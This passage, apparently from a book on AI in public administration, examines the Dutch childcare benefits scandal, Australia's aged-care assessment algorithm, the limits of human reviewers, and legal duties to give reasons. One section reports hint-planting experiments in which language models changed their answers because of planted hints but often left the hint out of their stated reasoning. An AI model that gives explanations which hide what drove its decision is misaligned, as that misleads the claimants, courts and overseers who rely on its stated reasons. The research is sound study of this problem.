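An official reviewed each application selected for its high score before any refusal, while the others were presumably approved automatically. This is close to the arrangement that might suit Maria's hardship claim, in which software may approve but only a person may refuse. It gave Dutch parents little protection, because the official had to apply the all-or-nothing rule. If €190 was missing, the official would have sent the same demand however carefully they had checked the file.

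These officials lacked the authority to reach a different outcome, and better training or more time with each file wouldn't have changed that. Experiments on how well reviewers catch a machine's errors are of little relevance here, because the error was in the rule, not in the machine's output. A right to human intervention would have run into the same problem as in Robodebt, because the rule bound the human too. The GDPR's Article 22 probably didn't cover these decisions anyway, since an official made them.

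Parents could ask the tax office to reconsider, but the office seldom held a hearing and often failed to correct mistakes at that stage. Some parents then went to court with an incomplete file. Other investigators found that the tax office had withheld documents. The Raad van State saw no sign of this in the appeals it heard, but parents and their lawyers told it that papers they had sent to the office were missing from the court's file. In some cases the judges let them submit more information.

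The office also ignored advice from its own lawyer. It had abruptly stopped paying childcare benefits to families who used a particular childminding agency in Eindhoven, and in March 2017 the highest court ruled that it had acted carelessly and broken the rules on suspending payments. Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax office and now head of the redress operation, wrote a memo advising it to compensate the parents. The accountancy firm PwC later concluded that the office had done nothing with the memo.

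### Eight years of the same answer

The childcare law required parents to account for the money, but didn't specify what should happen if they could account for only part of it. The tax office decided that those parents should lose the whole benefit. The highest court accepted this reading in 2011 and 2012, in cases where it seemed reasonable. In one, the parents could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received. Some childminding agencies were fraudulent, and a few parents had handed over their login details to people who then claimed in their names.

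Over the years the gaps in the cases became smaller, but the court kept its reading. The tax office argued that if parents only had to repay the contribution they had skipped, they would have no reason to pay it in the first place. Parliament had also deliberately left out a hardship clause. The advisory branch of the Raad van State had warned that a law applied to so many people needed one, but the government didn't follow the advice. Parliament wanted the office to be stricter about fraud, and in 2014 it rejected a motion to investigate how harsh the demands were and relax them somewhat.

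The district court in Rotterdam disagreed with the higher court and reduced demands in proportion to what was missing. It explained its reasons in a letter. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but the higher court never replied and didn't address the arguments in its rulings. The higher court's judges debated the strict line at length in 2014 and 2016. Some found it hard to raise their unease about individual cases because colleagues put so much weight on deciding all cases alike.

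The judges softened some results. They barred the tax office from going back more than five years, told it to overlook rounding differences, and from 2015 helped the parties settle about a hundred cases. The court now thinks these settlements probably kept it from finding a more general solution. It also believed the tax office's representatives when they said parents could get an affordable payment plan unless they had acted with intent or gross negligence. The judges could have asked more questions, but they saw little of what happened because disputes about collection went to the civil courts.

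On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position. In two rulings, it reinterpreted the same provisions and required the tax office to keep its demands in proportion to what the parents had done wrong. One of the families had received €15,937 for 2014 and could account for all but €2,174.30. Under the old interpretation they owed the whole sum, whereas a proportionate demand would be close to the missing amount. For 2015 they couldn't account for €8,016, so they would still owe about half of what they had received. The court also invited parents who had lost earlier cases to ask the office for a new decision. Parliament added hardship provisions to the law only afterwards. According to *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*, by Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues, the rulings put proportionality back at the centre of Dutch debate about the state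 and its citizens.

This complicates the lesson of Robodebt, where victims lacked an outside check with the power to stop the whole scheme. Dutch parents could and did appeal to a highest court that had this power. It gave 1,591 rulings on the allowance between 2008 and 2020, about a thousand of them on decisions to cut it to zero. Unlike the Australian tribunal, the court could set the law for everybody, but for eight years it set the wrong rule, so any official or district judge who doubted that rule was disagreeing with the highest court.

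### What the state must publish about its software

The same judges were much less trusting of software in environmental cases. AERIUS is a government program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or a road will add to protected nature areas, and authorities relied on it when granting permits. In May 2017 the court worried that outsiders couldn't check how such a program reached its results, which would put them at a disadvantage in any dispute. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without being asked.

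The second ruling concerned SyRI, a system that combined records from several public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state kept its risk model and indicators secret so that fraudsters couldn't adapt to them. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. People couldn't find out which facts might mark them as a risk, and nobody had to tell them that the system had flagged them. The judges, who couldn't verify how the model worked, ruled that the law was too opaque to be binding, but didn't order the state to publish the model. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, includes SyRI among its cases.

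The SyRI ruling fits the childcare model more closely than the AERIUS ruling does, because SyRI and the childcare model both selected people for investigation and left the decision to someone else. AERIUS calculated a figure on which the permit rested, so it's less certain that the duty in that ruling extends to risk scores. But parents needed the AERIUS requirement to publish without a request. The Raad van State notes that none of them complained about risk profiles on appeal, and they could hardly have complained about an indicator that the tax office had denied using.

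If the office had published its indicators, a lawyer could have challenged "Dutch or not Dutch" years earlier. Publication would not have helped against the demand for €4,700, because the all-or-nothing rule was already public. An agent would need a wider version of the AERIUS duty. Maria's city could publish the agent's instructions and the registers it may search, but it would struggle to list the agent's assumptions, because nobody wrote down how the agent should interpret "lives with" in cases the guidance doesn't cover.

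### Who was to blame

Parliament has investigated twice. In December 2020 a committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament itself and the courts. The committee thought the highest court should have used general principles of good administration to set the strict law aside. Van Ettekoven (2021), who led the court, answered that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to correct the judges on the law. By November 2021, his court had conceded that it could and should have changed course sooner, and had apologised. In February 2024 a wider inquiry into the state's fraud policy published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), which found that all three branches of the state had failed and warned that the same thing could happen again.

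Outside the Netherlands the scandal is best known as a case of algorithmic discrimination, and the authority's findings about nationality are good evidence for this reading. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) analyses the model as an example of discrimination, but stresses that the scandal was much broader and involved the tax office's whole way of working. "Discrimination" describes the scandal more accurately than "algorithmic" does, because staff searched for Ghanaians and Bulgarians without using the model, and removing the nationality indicator in 2018 did not make the demands smaller.

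Others blame harsh legislation. Parliament refused to include a hardship clause and pressed for a tough line on fraud, and a minority of legal scholars still think the court's old reading was correct, though most think it was wrong. The law made the strict reading easy to defend but did not require it. Judges in Rotterdam reduced demands under the same statute, and the highest court later did the same before parliament amended it.

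The courts therefore seem to bear a large share of the blame, but not all of it. They didn't invent the all-or-nothing rule, and the tax office gave them a false picture of its effects. An earlier change would have greatly helped a parent with €190 missing. It wouldn't have helped parents who could prove nothing, possibly including some whose agency had cheated them, because the Raad van State still considers full repayment proportionate in such cases. Foreign parents came under suspicion more often because of the nationality indicator and the searches, not because of the courts' failure. The strict rule explains why suspicion did so much harm.

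An AI agent with the same instructions would have found the missing €190 faster, and in far more files than officials had time to read. It could also have added up the results and given the tax office a monthly list of every family whose debt was more than ten times the amount the family couldn't account for. The judges say they understood the scale of the problem only gradually, from a long series of separate cases. With such a list, they would have understood it much sooner. But the office would have had to compile the list and hand it over, and it misled its regulator for almost two years.

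## Does a human reviewer correct the machine?

The Dutch officials couldn't have helped the mother with €190 missing, however carefully they read her file, because the all-or-nothing rule bound them too. But many reviewers can disagree with a machine, and all four views of automated decisions depend on their using that power. Coglianese and Lehr think officials keep their authority partly because they can override an algorithm. The case for human judgement requires an officer who actually weighs Maria's hardship claim, and European data protection law entitles her to a person who can change the result. Even Caputo's dossier covers how often officers overrule the system.

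Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence justifies. An officer with this bias might sign Maria's refusal although the file contains her brother's new lease, or might never think of the hardship clause because the agent's draft doesn't mention it. The second mistake is harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that some people have the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, and prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. An officer with this aversion would often override the agent and make its decisions worse, so a high override rate doesn't prove that review is working.

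### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green made the best-known argument against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some protect an official's discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green first objects that these policies have little basis in evidence. Most research suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases or make up for its rigidity.

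The second objection is that if reviewers can't do the job, requiring them creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool because a person will check the results, and if the results are bad, the agency and its vendor can blame that person. Green would instead make agencies show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of review they plan. The public would then have to approve the plan.

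Green's second objection is only as strong as the first. If an officer catches a third of the agent's mistakes, then without the officer those mistakes would reach claimants too. The objection therefore depends largely on how many mistakes reviewers catch, and the experimental results on that are more mixed than Green's summary suggests.

### What the experiments found

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three early experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction about somebody, along with other information that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm any more than the expert in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. The second group did follow advice more readily when it matched a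 stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made them wary.

This is good news about automation bias in a narrow sense, but it doesn't show that the officials were good at catching errors, because people can defer too much to both experts and algorithms.

In a larger study of discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with an AI's advice. Some got a generic AI that discriminated, and others got one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. Replacing the generic AI with the fair one did reduce gender bias, but not nationality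 bias. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

The professionals don't seem to have stopped thinking. Their choices reflected their own preferences about as much with the AI as without it.

Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants. Without AI, or with a neutral AI, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. With a simulated AI that favoured one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious bias first made them up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype of the job. OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarises the research, says the human in the loop passes on the AI's bias instead of filtering it out. That is fair, but the applicants were equally well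 qualified, so following the advice wasn't wrong in any one case. The bias showed only across many choices, which makes it hard to notice for a reviewer who sees one file at a time.

Doctors checking a language model had an easier task in this respect, because each case had a right answer. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73%, while the doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85%. A doctor who believed every planted mistake would probably have scored far less than 73%, so they evidently caught many of the mistakes. But they missed enough to lower their scores, despite having far more training than a housing officer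 is likely to get.

### When review helped

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on a child-abuse hotline there decide which reports to investigate, and software gives them a risk score based on public records. For a time, a technical problem fed the software wrong data, so it displayed wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared staff decisions with both the displayed scores and the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

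These workers were doing their real job, unlike most participants in experiments. They had also heard the caller's account, which the score left out, so they had their own reason to think a score was too high or too low. That probably explains much of their success. An officer who knows only what the agent has written doesn't have this advantage.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

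This is awkward for the law because an average reviewer will add less accuracy as agents improve. A city could still want officers to review claims where they have information the agent lacks, such as what Maria said on the phone. It might also want an officer to decide hardship claims for reasons of authority rather than accuracy. But if it has an officer sign every draft only to reduce errors, it should check that errors fall.

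### An assessor who may not disagree

In Australian home care for older people, the law took the reviewer's authority away. Since 1 November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much subsidised care older people receive at home, and how soon. An assessor visits or phones, asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers, which can take three hours for someone with complex needs. The software then assigns a funding level and a priority category. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it is closer to Robodebt's software than to an AI agent.

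A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision but can't change the funding level. At a Senate hearing, David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the health department answered that delegates check whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Assessors can write notes in their own words, which help them draft a support plan later, but the algorithm doesn't use the notes.

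The department had a serious reason for not giving assessors an override, which would bring back some of the old system's inconsistency. Under that system, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Between 20% and 25% of home care packages were approved at level four in 2024–25, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. People there may have been frailer, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

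But the government handled the change badly. Officials told the hearing that it had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the May 2024 budget. Yet HelloCare (2025) reports that guidance issued in May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the results. An early trial also included the override, so it tested a different arrangement from the one the public got. And Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials admitted they hadn't consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

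The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) gives the clearest account of how results go wrong. The algorithm first gives heavy weight to physical independence, so it can treat a woman with dementia as independent because she is physically able to shower, even if she is unsafe doing so alone. This can steer her towards a low funding level before the algorithm considers her dementia. An assessor visiting her at home could see the problem but was unable to act on it.

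People started to challenge the results. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department had received 989 requests for review by early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Of the 606 requests it had finalised, 132 led to a changed decision, 92 to a confirmed one, 215 were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. (Liao's figures leave 65 unexplained.) The department therefore changed 59% of the decisions that it either changed or confirmed. By the time of the earlier Senate hearing, it had finalised 181 requests and changed 24 decisions.

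The 59% doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, since people with plainly wrong results are the most likely to ask for a review. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, but these are also a selected group. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation that the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened in April, but didn't establish an error rate either. Officials couldn't tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged a result. The department could have collected this information with very little extra work by asking each assessor to record the level they would have chosen, even if their answer had no effect on the result.

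Some assessors seem to override the tool's result by changing what they enter. HelloCare (2026) quotes a delegate in a Facebook group who saw colleagues entering clinically inaccurate information and could see that it affected the outcome. This is one anecdote, but it's easy to believe, because assessors who can't change the result directly still control the inputs. A hidden override is worse than an open one because it helps only clients whose assessors are willing to enter false information, and it corrupts the data the department needs to improve the tool.

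The department blamed wrong results on what assessors had entered, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. This clearly illustrates Green's point, because the assessors took the blame for results that the law forbade them to correct.

### Parliament and the override

Liao reports that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool kept failing to recognise how urgent their cases were. Later that month, it moved to let assessors correct genuine mistakes in a finished assessment. Previously, the person's only option was a formal review lasting up to 90 days. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) explains that if the second assessment gives a different funding level, the assessor's manager picks the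 more appropriate one. This helps when someone ticked the wrong box, but not in the case of the woman with dementia, whose answers were all correct.

On 2 July, the Senate passed a bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the result could be overturned if the tool had underestimated somebody's needs or priority. The bill would also require more transparent decision notices and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. The minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost A$6–11 billion and lengthen waiting times by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated.

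That same morning, Rae promised only that a delegate who thought the tool had failed to capture a person's needs could refer the case to the head of the department, who could then decide it. Rae expected this to affect a small number of people. The Inspector-General of Aged Care thought the plan fell well short of letting clinicians decide, and pointed out that Australia trusts their judgement in other parts of the health system.

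The main finding of the Ombudsman's 26 October report was that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The department also hadn't complied with the Robodebt commission's two recommendations on automation. It replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and drawn on more than 200,000 later assessments, but the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman wanted delegates to be able to substitute their own decision where a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this and cited its referral route, which should open in January 2027.

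In late November, a Senate committee again called for legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). Evidently, the Senate's July vote had not given them that power. An independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

The referral route might work for rare cases, but dementia isn't rare among people who need home care, and the head of a department can't personally reconsider thousands of assessments. An override would be quicker, but it wouldn't repair the scoring, as Yesil Science points out. Its larger benefit might be the record it leaves. If assessors overrode the tool in half of all dementia cases and gave the same reason each time, the department would know which rule to change. Once it changed the rule, people with dementia would no longer depend on having an assessor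 confident enough to override the tool.

### Four hundred drafts a day

Suppose Maria's city gives its officers full authority to overrule the agent, but the agent drafts 400 decisions a day and one officer signs them all. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer has 72 seconds for each draft. That's long enough to read a one-page letter but not a lease, let alone phone Maria.

Suppose also that 5% of the drafts are wrong, or 20 a day, and that an officer working at this speed catches 30% of them. The officer then corrects six wrong drafts and misses 14. If the officer also reverses 1% of the 380 correct drafts, that adds about four new mistakes, so a full day of review reduces the number of wrong decisions by about two.

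Spending twelve minutes on every draft would take ten officers. A city that bought the agent to save on staff won't hire them, so it might ask the one officer it has to check 40 drafts properly and let the other 360 go out. Assume that the officer then catches 80% of the errors in the drafts they check:

| What the officer does | Drafts checked | Time for each | Wrong drafts among them | Errors caught |
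|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs every draft | 400 | 72 seconds | 20 | 6 |
| Checks a random sample | 40 | 12 minutes | 2 | 1.6 |
| Checks the riskiest drafts | 40 | 12 minutes | 10 | 8 |

The numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that the city can identify the tenth of drafts that contains half of the errors. If those 40 drafts contained fewer than eight of the 20 errors, quick signing would catch more. Checking a random sample corrects very few wrong decisions. But after 20 working days the officer has checked 800 drafts and found about 32 errors, so the city can tell roughly how often the agent fails and on what kinds of claim. The city needs that information to know which drafts are risky, so some random checking is worth the officer's time.

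If the city sends out 360 drafts unread, no human decides those claims, and the city needs legal authority for that. Having a reviewer sign a draft after 72 seconds makes the problem less visible but may not solve it.

### What a reviewer needs

More time won't help much if the officer spends it rereading the agent's argument. The hotline staff could spot a wrong score because they had information from another source. This is harder with an agent than with a score, because the agent chooses which documents to quote and may leave the brother's lease out of its draft. The city could first show the officer Maria's letter and the register entry, and have them record who lives in the flat before they see the agent's conclusion. This is slow, so it makes sense only for the finding that settles the claim. A summary from a second agent would be quicker, but that agent may well make the same mistake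 if it runs on the same model.

As the Australian case shows, the officer needs authority over the result, not just the data entry. The officer should probably also be able to prompt changes to the guidance. If an officer keeps overriding the agent for the same reason, the guidance may be at fault, and somebody has to be responsible for reading those reasons and changing it.

Disagreeing with the machine also has to be easy. In many offices, the officer could probably approve a draft with one click, while overriding it would mean writing a justification, persuading a supervisor and closing fewer cases that day. The hotline staff overrode wrong scores despite such an obstacle, but a child's safety was at stake, and fewer people will take the trouble over a small housing payment. The city could ask for two lines of reasons whichever way the officer decides, and leave overrides out of performance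 targets. Studies reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggest that people rely more on the machine under time pressure and less when they have to answer to others.

Finally, the city has to measure the review, since a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the officer is still reading. Airports have a similar problem with X-ray screeners, who almost never see a weapon, so they add images of fake weapons to the scans of real bags. The city could plant drafts with known errors in the officer's queue, with a safeguard to stop them reaching any claimant. An officer who catches nine out of ten is reading the files. If officers catch only three out of ten, the city should stop telling claimants that a person has checked their case. Running this test in a trial, before the agent handles any live claims, would give the city the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce in advance.

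## Can an agent give the reasons the law requires?

An officer who checks the agent's draft mostly reads the agent's account of why the city should refuse Maria. If the officer signs, that account becomes the city's reasons, and any court that hears the case will start from it. Language models write such accounts quickly and well, but even a well-written account that is correct about Maria may not describe what led the agent to refuse her.

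### What reasons are for

Reasons let the person respond. If the letter mentions the brother, Maria knows to send his new lease. Caputo adds that an explanation tailored to the case keeps appeals focused on what people dispute. Reasons also let a court check that the decision was legal. Without them, a judge can't tell whether the city refused Maria over her income or her rudeness on the phone.

Having to give reasons also disciplines the person deciding. An officer who has to write down why the brother counts as living with Maria may go looking for the evidence and find none. Bridget Dooling, a law professor quoted in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, warns that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

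The same letter can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A letter that names the brother helps Maria even if the agent made up that reason after refusing her. It doesn't help the court, which would be checking a ground that had nothing to do with the refusal. It also doesn't make anyone decide more carefully if the officer only reads it.

### *Chenery* and *State Farm*

In American federal law, a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it decided. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company, as other holders could. The SEC relied on its reading of the courts' rules about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those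 rules didn't require the refusal. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's experience justified the result. The Court wouldn't consider this argument, because the SEC hadn't decided on that basis. The SEC then reconsidered and reached the same result, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld the decision in 1947.

*State Farm* (1983) adds that the grounds must make sense. The road safety regulator had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. It expected manufacturers to fit automatic belts that people could detach, so it thought the requirement might save few lives. But in that case it could have required airbags, and it never considered doing so. The Court held that an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Otherwise its decision is "arbitrary and capricious", and the Administrative Procedure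 Act (APA) tells courts to set it aside. An agent that refused Maria without looking at the hardship clause would make much the same mistake as the regulator. (The APA covers only federal agencies, so Maria's city would answer to state law, where courts often apply similar tests.)

Caputo reads *Chenery* as requiring an agency's true reasons, not plausible ones it invents later. In practice the rule mainly stops lawyers from supplying a new reason in court, and it doesn't govern who drafts the original one. If the agent refuses Maria and gives its reasons in the same letter, the city can defend the refusal on those grounds. The letter then satisfies *Chenery* on its face, even if something else in the file caused the refusal.

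Courts rarely discover such a mismatch, because they don't normally question officials about how they reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. They made an exception in 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Documents showed that he had decided to add the question before he looked for a reason.

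Where English law does require reasons, courts distrust reasons given after the decision. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council refused to house a family who said that relatives had harassed them in their previous home. The council wrote to them that it wasn't satisfied the harassment had happened. In court, the council's officer gave a different reason, that the family could reasonably have stayed there even if the harassment had happened. The Court of Appeal didn't let the council replace its original reason with the new one.

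EU law imposes a more general duty. The treaties require EU institutions to state reasons for their legal acts, and institutions must normally give those reasons with the decision. National authorities owe similar reasons when they apply EU law. For automated decisions, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling also entitles people to know the principles "actually applied", which is close to a right to the agent's true reasons.

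### Plausible and faithful

Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces readers and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss what influenced the output.

A language model produces its answer through calculations on billions of numbers. If somebody then asks why it gave that answer, the model runs more calculations, which produce text that fits the question and the answer. Nothing guarantees that this text reports the earlier calculations. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is better because the written steps can influence the answer. But other things can also influence the answer without appearing in the text.

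Nobody can read the true reasons off the numbers to compare them with the text, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. The best-known test plants a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used it as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint might state that a Stanford professor favours answer C.
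3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint evidently influenced those.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, which switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

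The test was different, so the higher average doesn't prove that models improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly. A second way of counting raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. So the exact percentages don't mean much, but both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

The kind of hint also mattered. The reasoning mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a claim that the model had given the same answer before in only 35.5%. If Maria applies again after her brother's move and her file still contains the first refusal, the agent might follow that refusal but write a letter that reads like a fresh decision. This is a guess, because the finding comes from exam questions rather than benefit claims, but an office could easily test it.

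Maria would also see only the letter, not the reasoning behind it. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. This needn't be concealment, since a short answer to an exam question has little room to mention a hint. But an office that keeps only the letters discards much of the evidence.

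### Does leaving something out make reasons false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any short text must leave out most of what happened inside the model. They asked three small models the same questions many times. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, which suggests that single attempts often left out the hint only because the text was selective. But the other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped when the researchers hid the hint in formatting or data tags.

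This is a good objection to calling the models deceptive. It helps a housing office less, because some omissions matter legally. If the landlord's complaint about late rent tipped the agent towards refusal, a letter that mentions only the brother is inadequate, even if every sentence in it is true.

A more favourable test asks whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short profiles of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then had to predict the answer for a similar patient, first without the original model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

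(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, though only by two to four points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Hong and Roth, tested human readers as well and also got positive results.

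But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A court that read only the first answer would have seen a plausible principle and missed the inconsistency. Explanations were least informative on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6%, against 43% for diagnosing diabetes. Explanations of decisions on hardship claims would probably score somewhere between the two, which is still low.

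### A true reason that doesn't help

Even a faithful reason can mislead the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for American food aid, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in savings and also owned a suitable home, either of which ruled them out. A model correctly told them that their savings were over the limit. If they had spent the savings and reapplied, the agency would have refused them because of the home.

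When several rules blocked a request, a person who changed everything the explanation cited could get it approved in 92% to 99% of cases with the best models and 23% to 70% with the smallest. Performance fell as the number of blocking rules rose, and with four or more, most of the models that reason before answering dropped below 80%.

Checking whether the stated reasons were true didn't catch the problem. Other models judging the explanations rated 84% to 89% of them highly for correctness, whether or not acting on them would have worked. When Arunkumar V asked the strongest judge whether the request would succeed after the changes, it separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. A human reviewer should probably ask the same question.

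The simplest remedy was adding one sentence that told the model to list every rule that blocked the request. This raised the success rate of every weaker model by 14 to 61 percentage points. Telling the model to explain what the person should change made almost no difference.

### Officials make up reasons too

Human reasons often fail the same tests. Psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and they talked about quality instead. Caputo cites this research to argue that an examiner who refuses a disability claim may not know why. Nobody can directly observe the examiner's reasoning, so administrative law requires documents, and experienced officials learn to write documents that survive review.

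Caputo thinks a machine's reasoning could eventually be easier to inspect than an official's. *Interpretability* researchers study which parts of a model become active as it works. In time, their methods might show whether a model really considered an alternative that a member of the public had proposed, or whether its activity matched a pattern associated with deception. Courts cannot inspect an official's thinking in this way. Caputo calls the field young and its progress uncertain, so no office can rely on it yet.

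The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* argues that courts shouldn't give software the leeway they give people. Courts accept officials' stated reasons because somebody has to decide and nobody can read minds, but an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower protections let them speak up if the stated reason is false. The article adds that an agency can't rule out the influence of improper factors when a vendor trained the model on material such as social media posts, which may include racist remarks.

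Fluent text may also weaken review. An officer who can't write a convincing refusal may start to wonder whether to refuse the claim at all, but an agent will nearly always find something to write. *Some First Principles* notes that models will produce weak but arguable points if a user asks for them, even indirectly. A court can't tell from ten polished pages how much thought went into them.

The sceptics are right that good prose is no longer even weak evidence of effort, but they overlook one advantage of software. An office can change one fact in Maria's file and run the agent again, with no memory of its first decision, to see whether it still refuses her. It can repeat this test as often as it likes, which is impossible with an official, whose memory can't be wiped.

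### Regulations drafted by AI

The same questions came up in 2026 over federal regulations, where an agency's written justification can run to hundreds of pages. The Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft proposed rules within minutes. The DOGE plan for cutting regulations went further. According to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, the plan was supposed to save 93% of the working hours and gave a human 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal.

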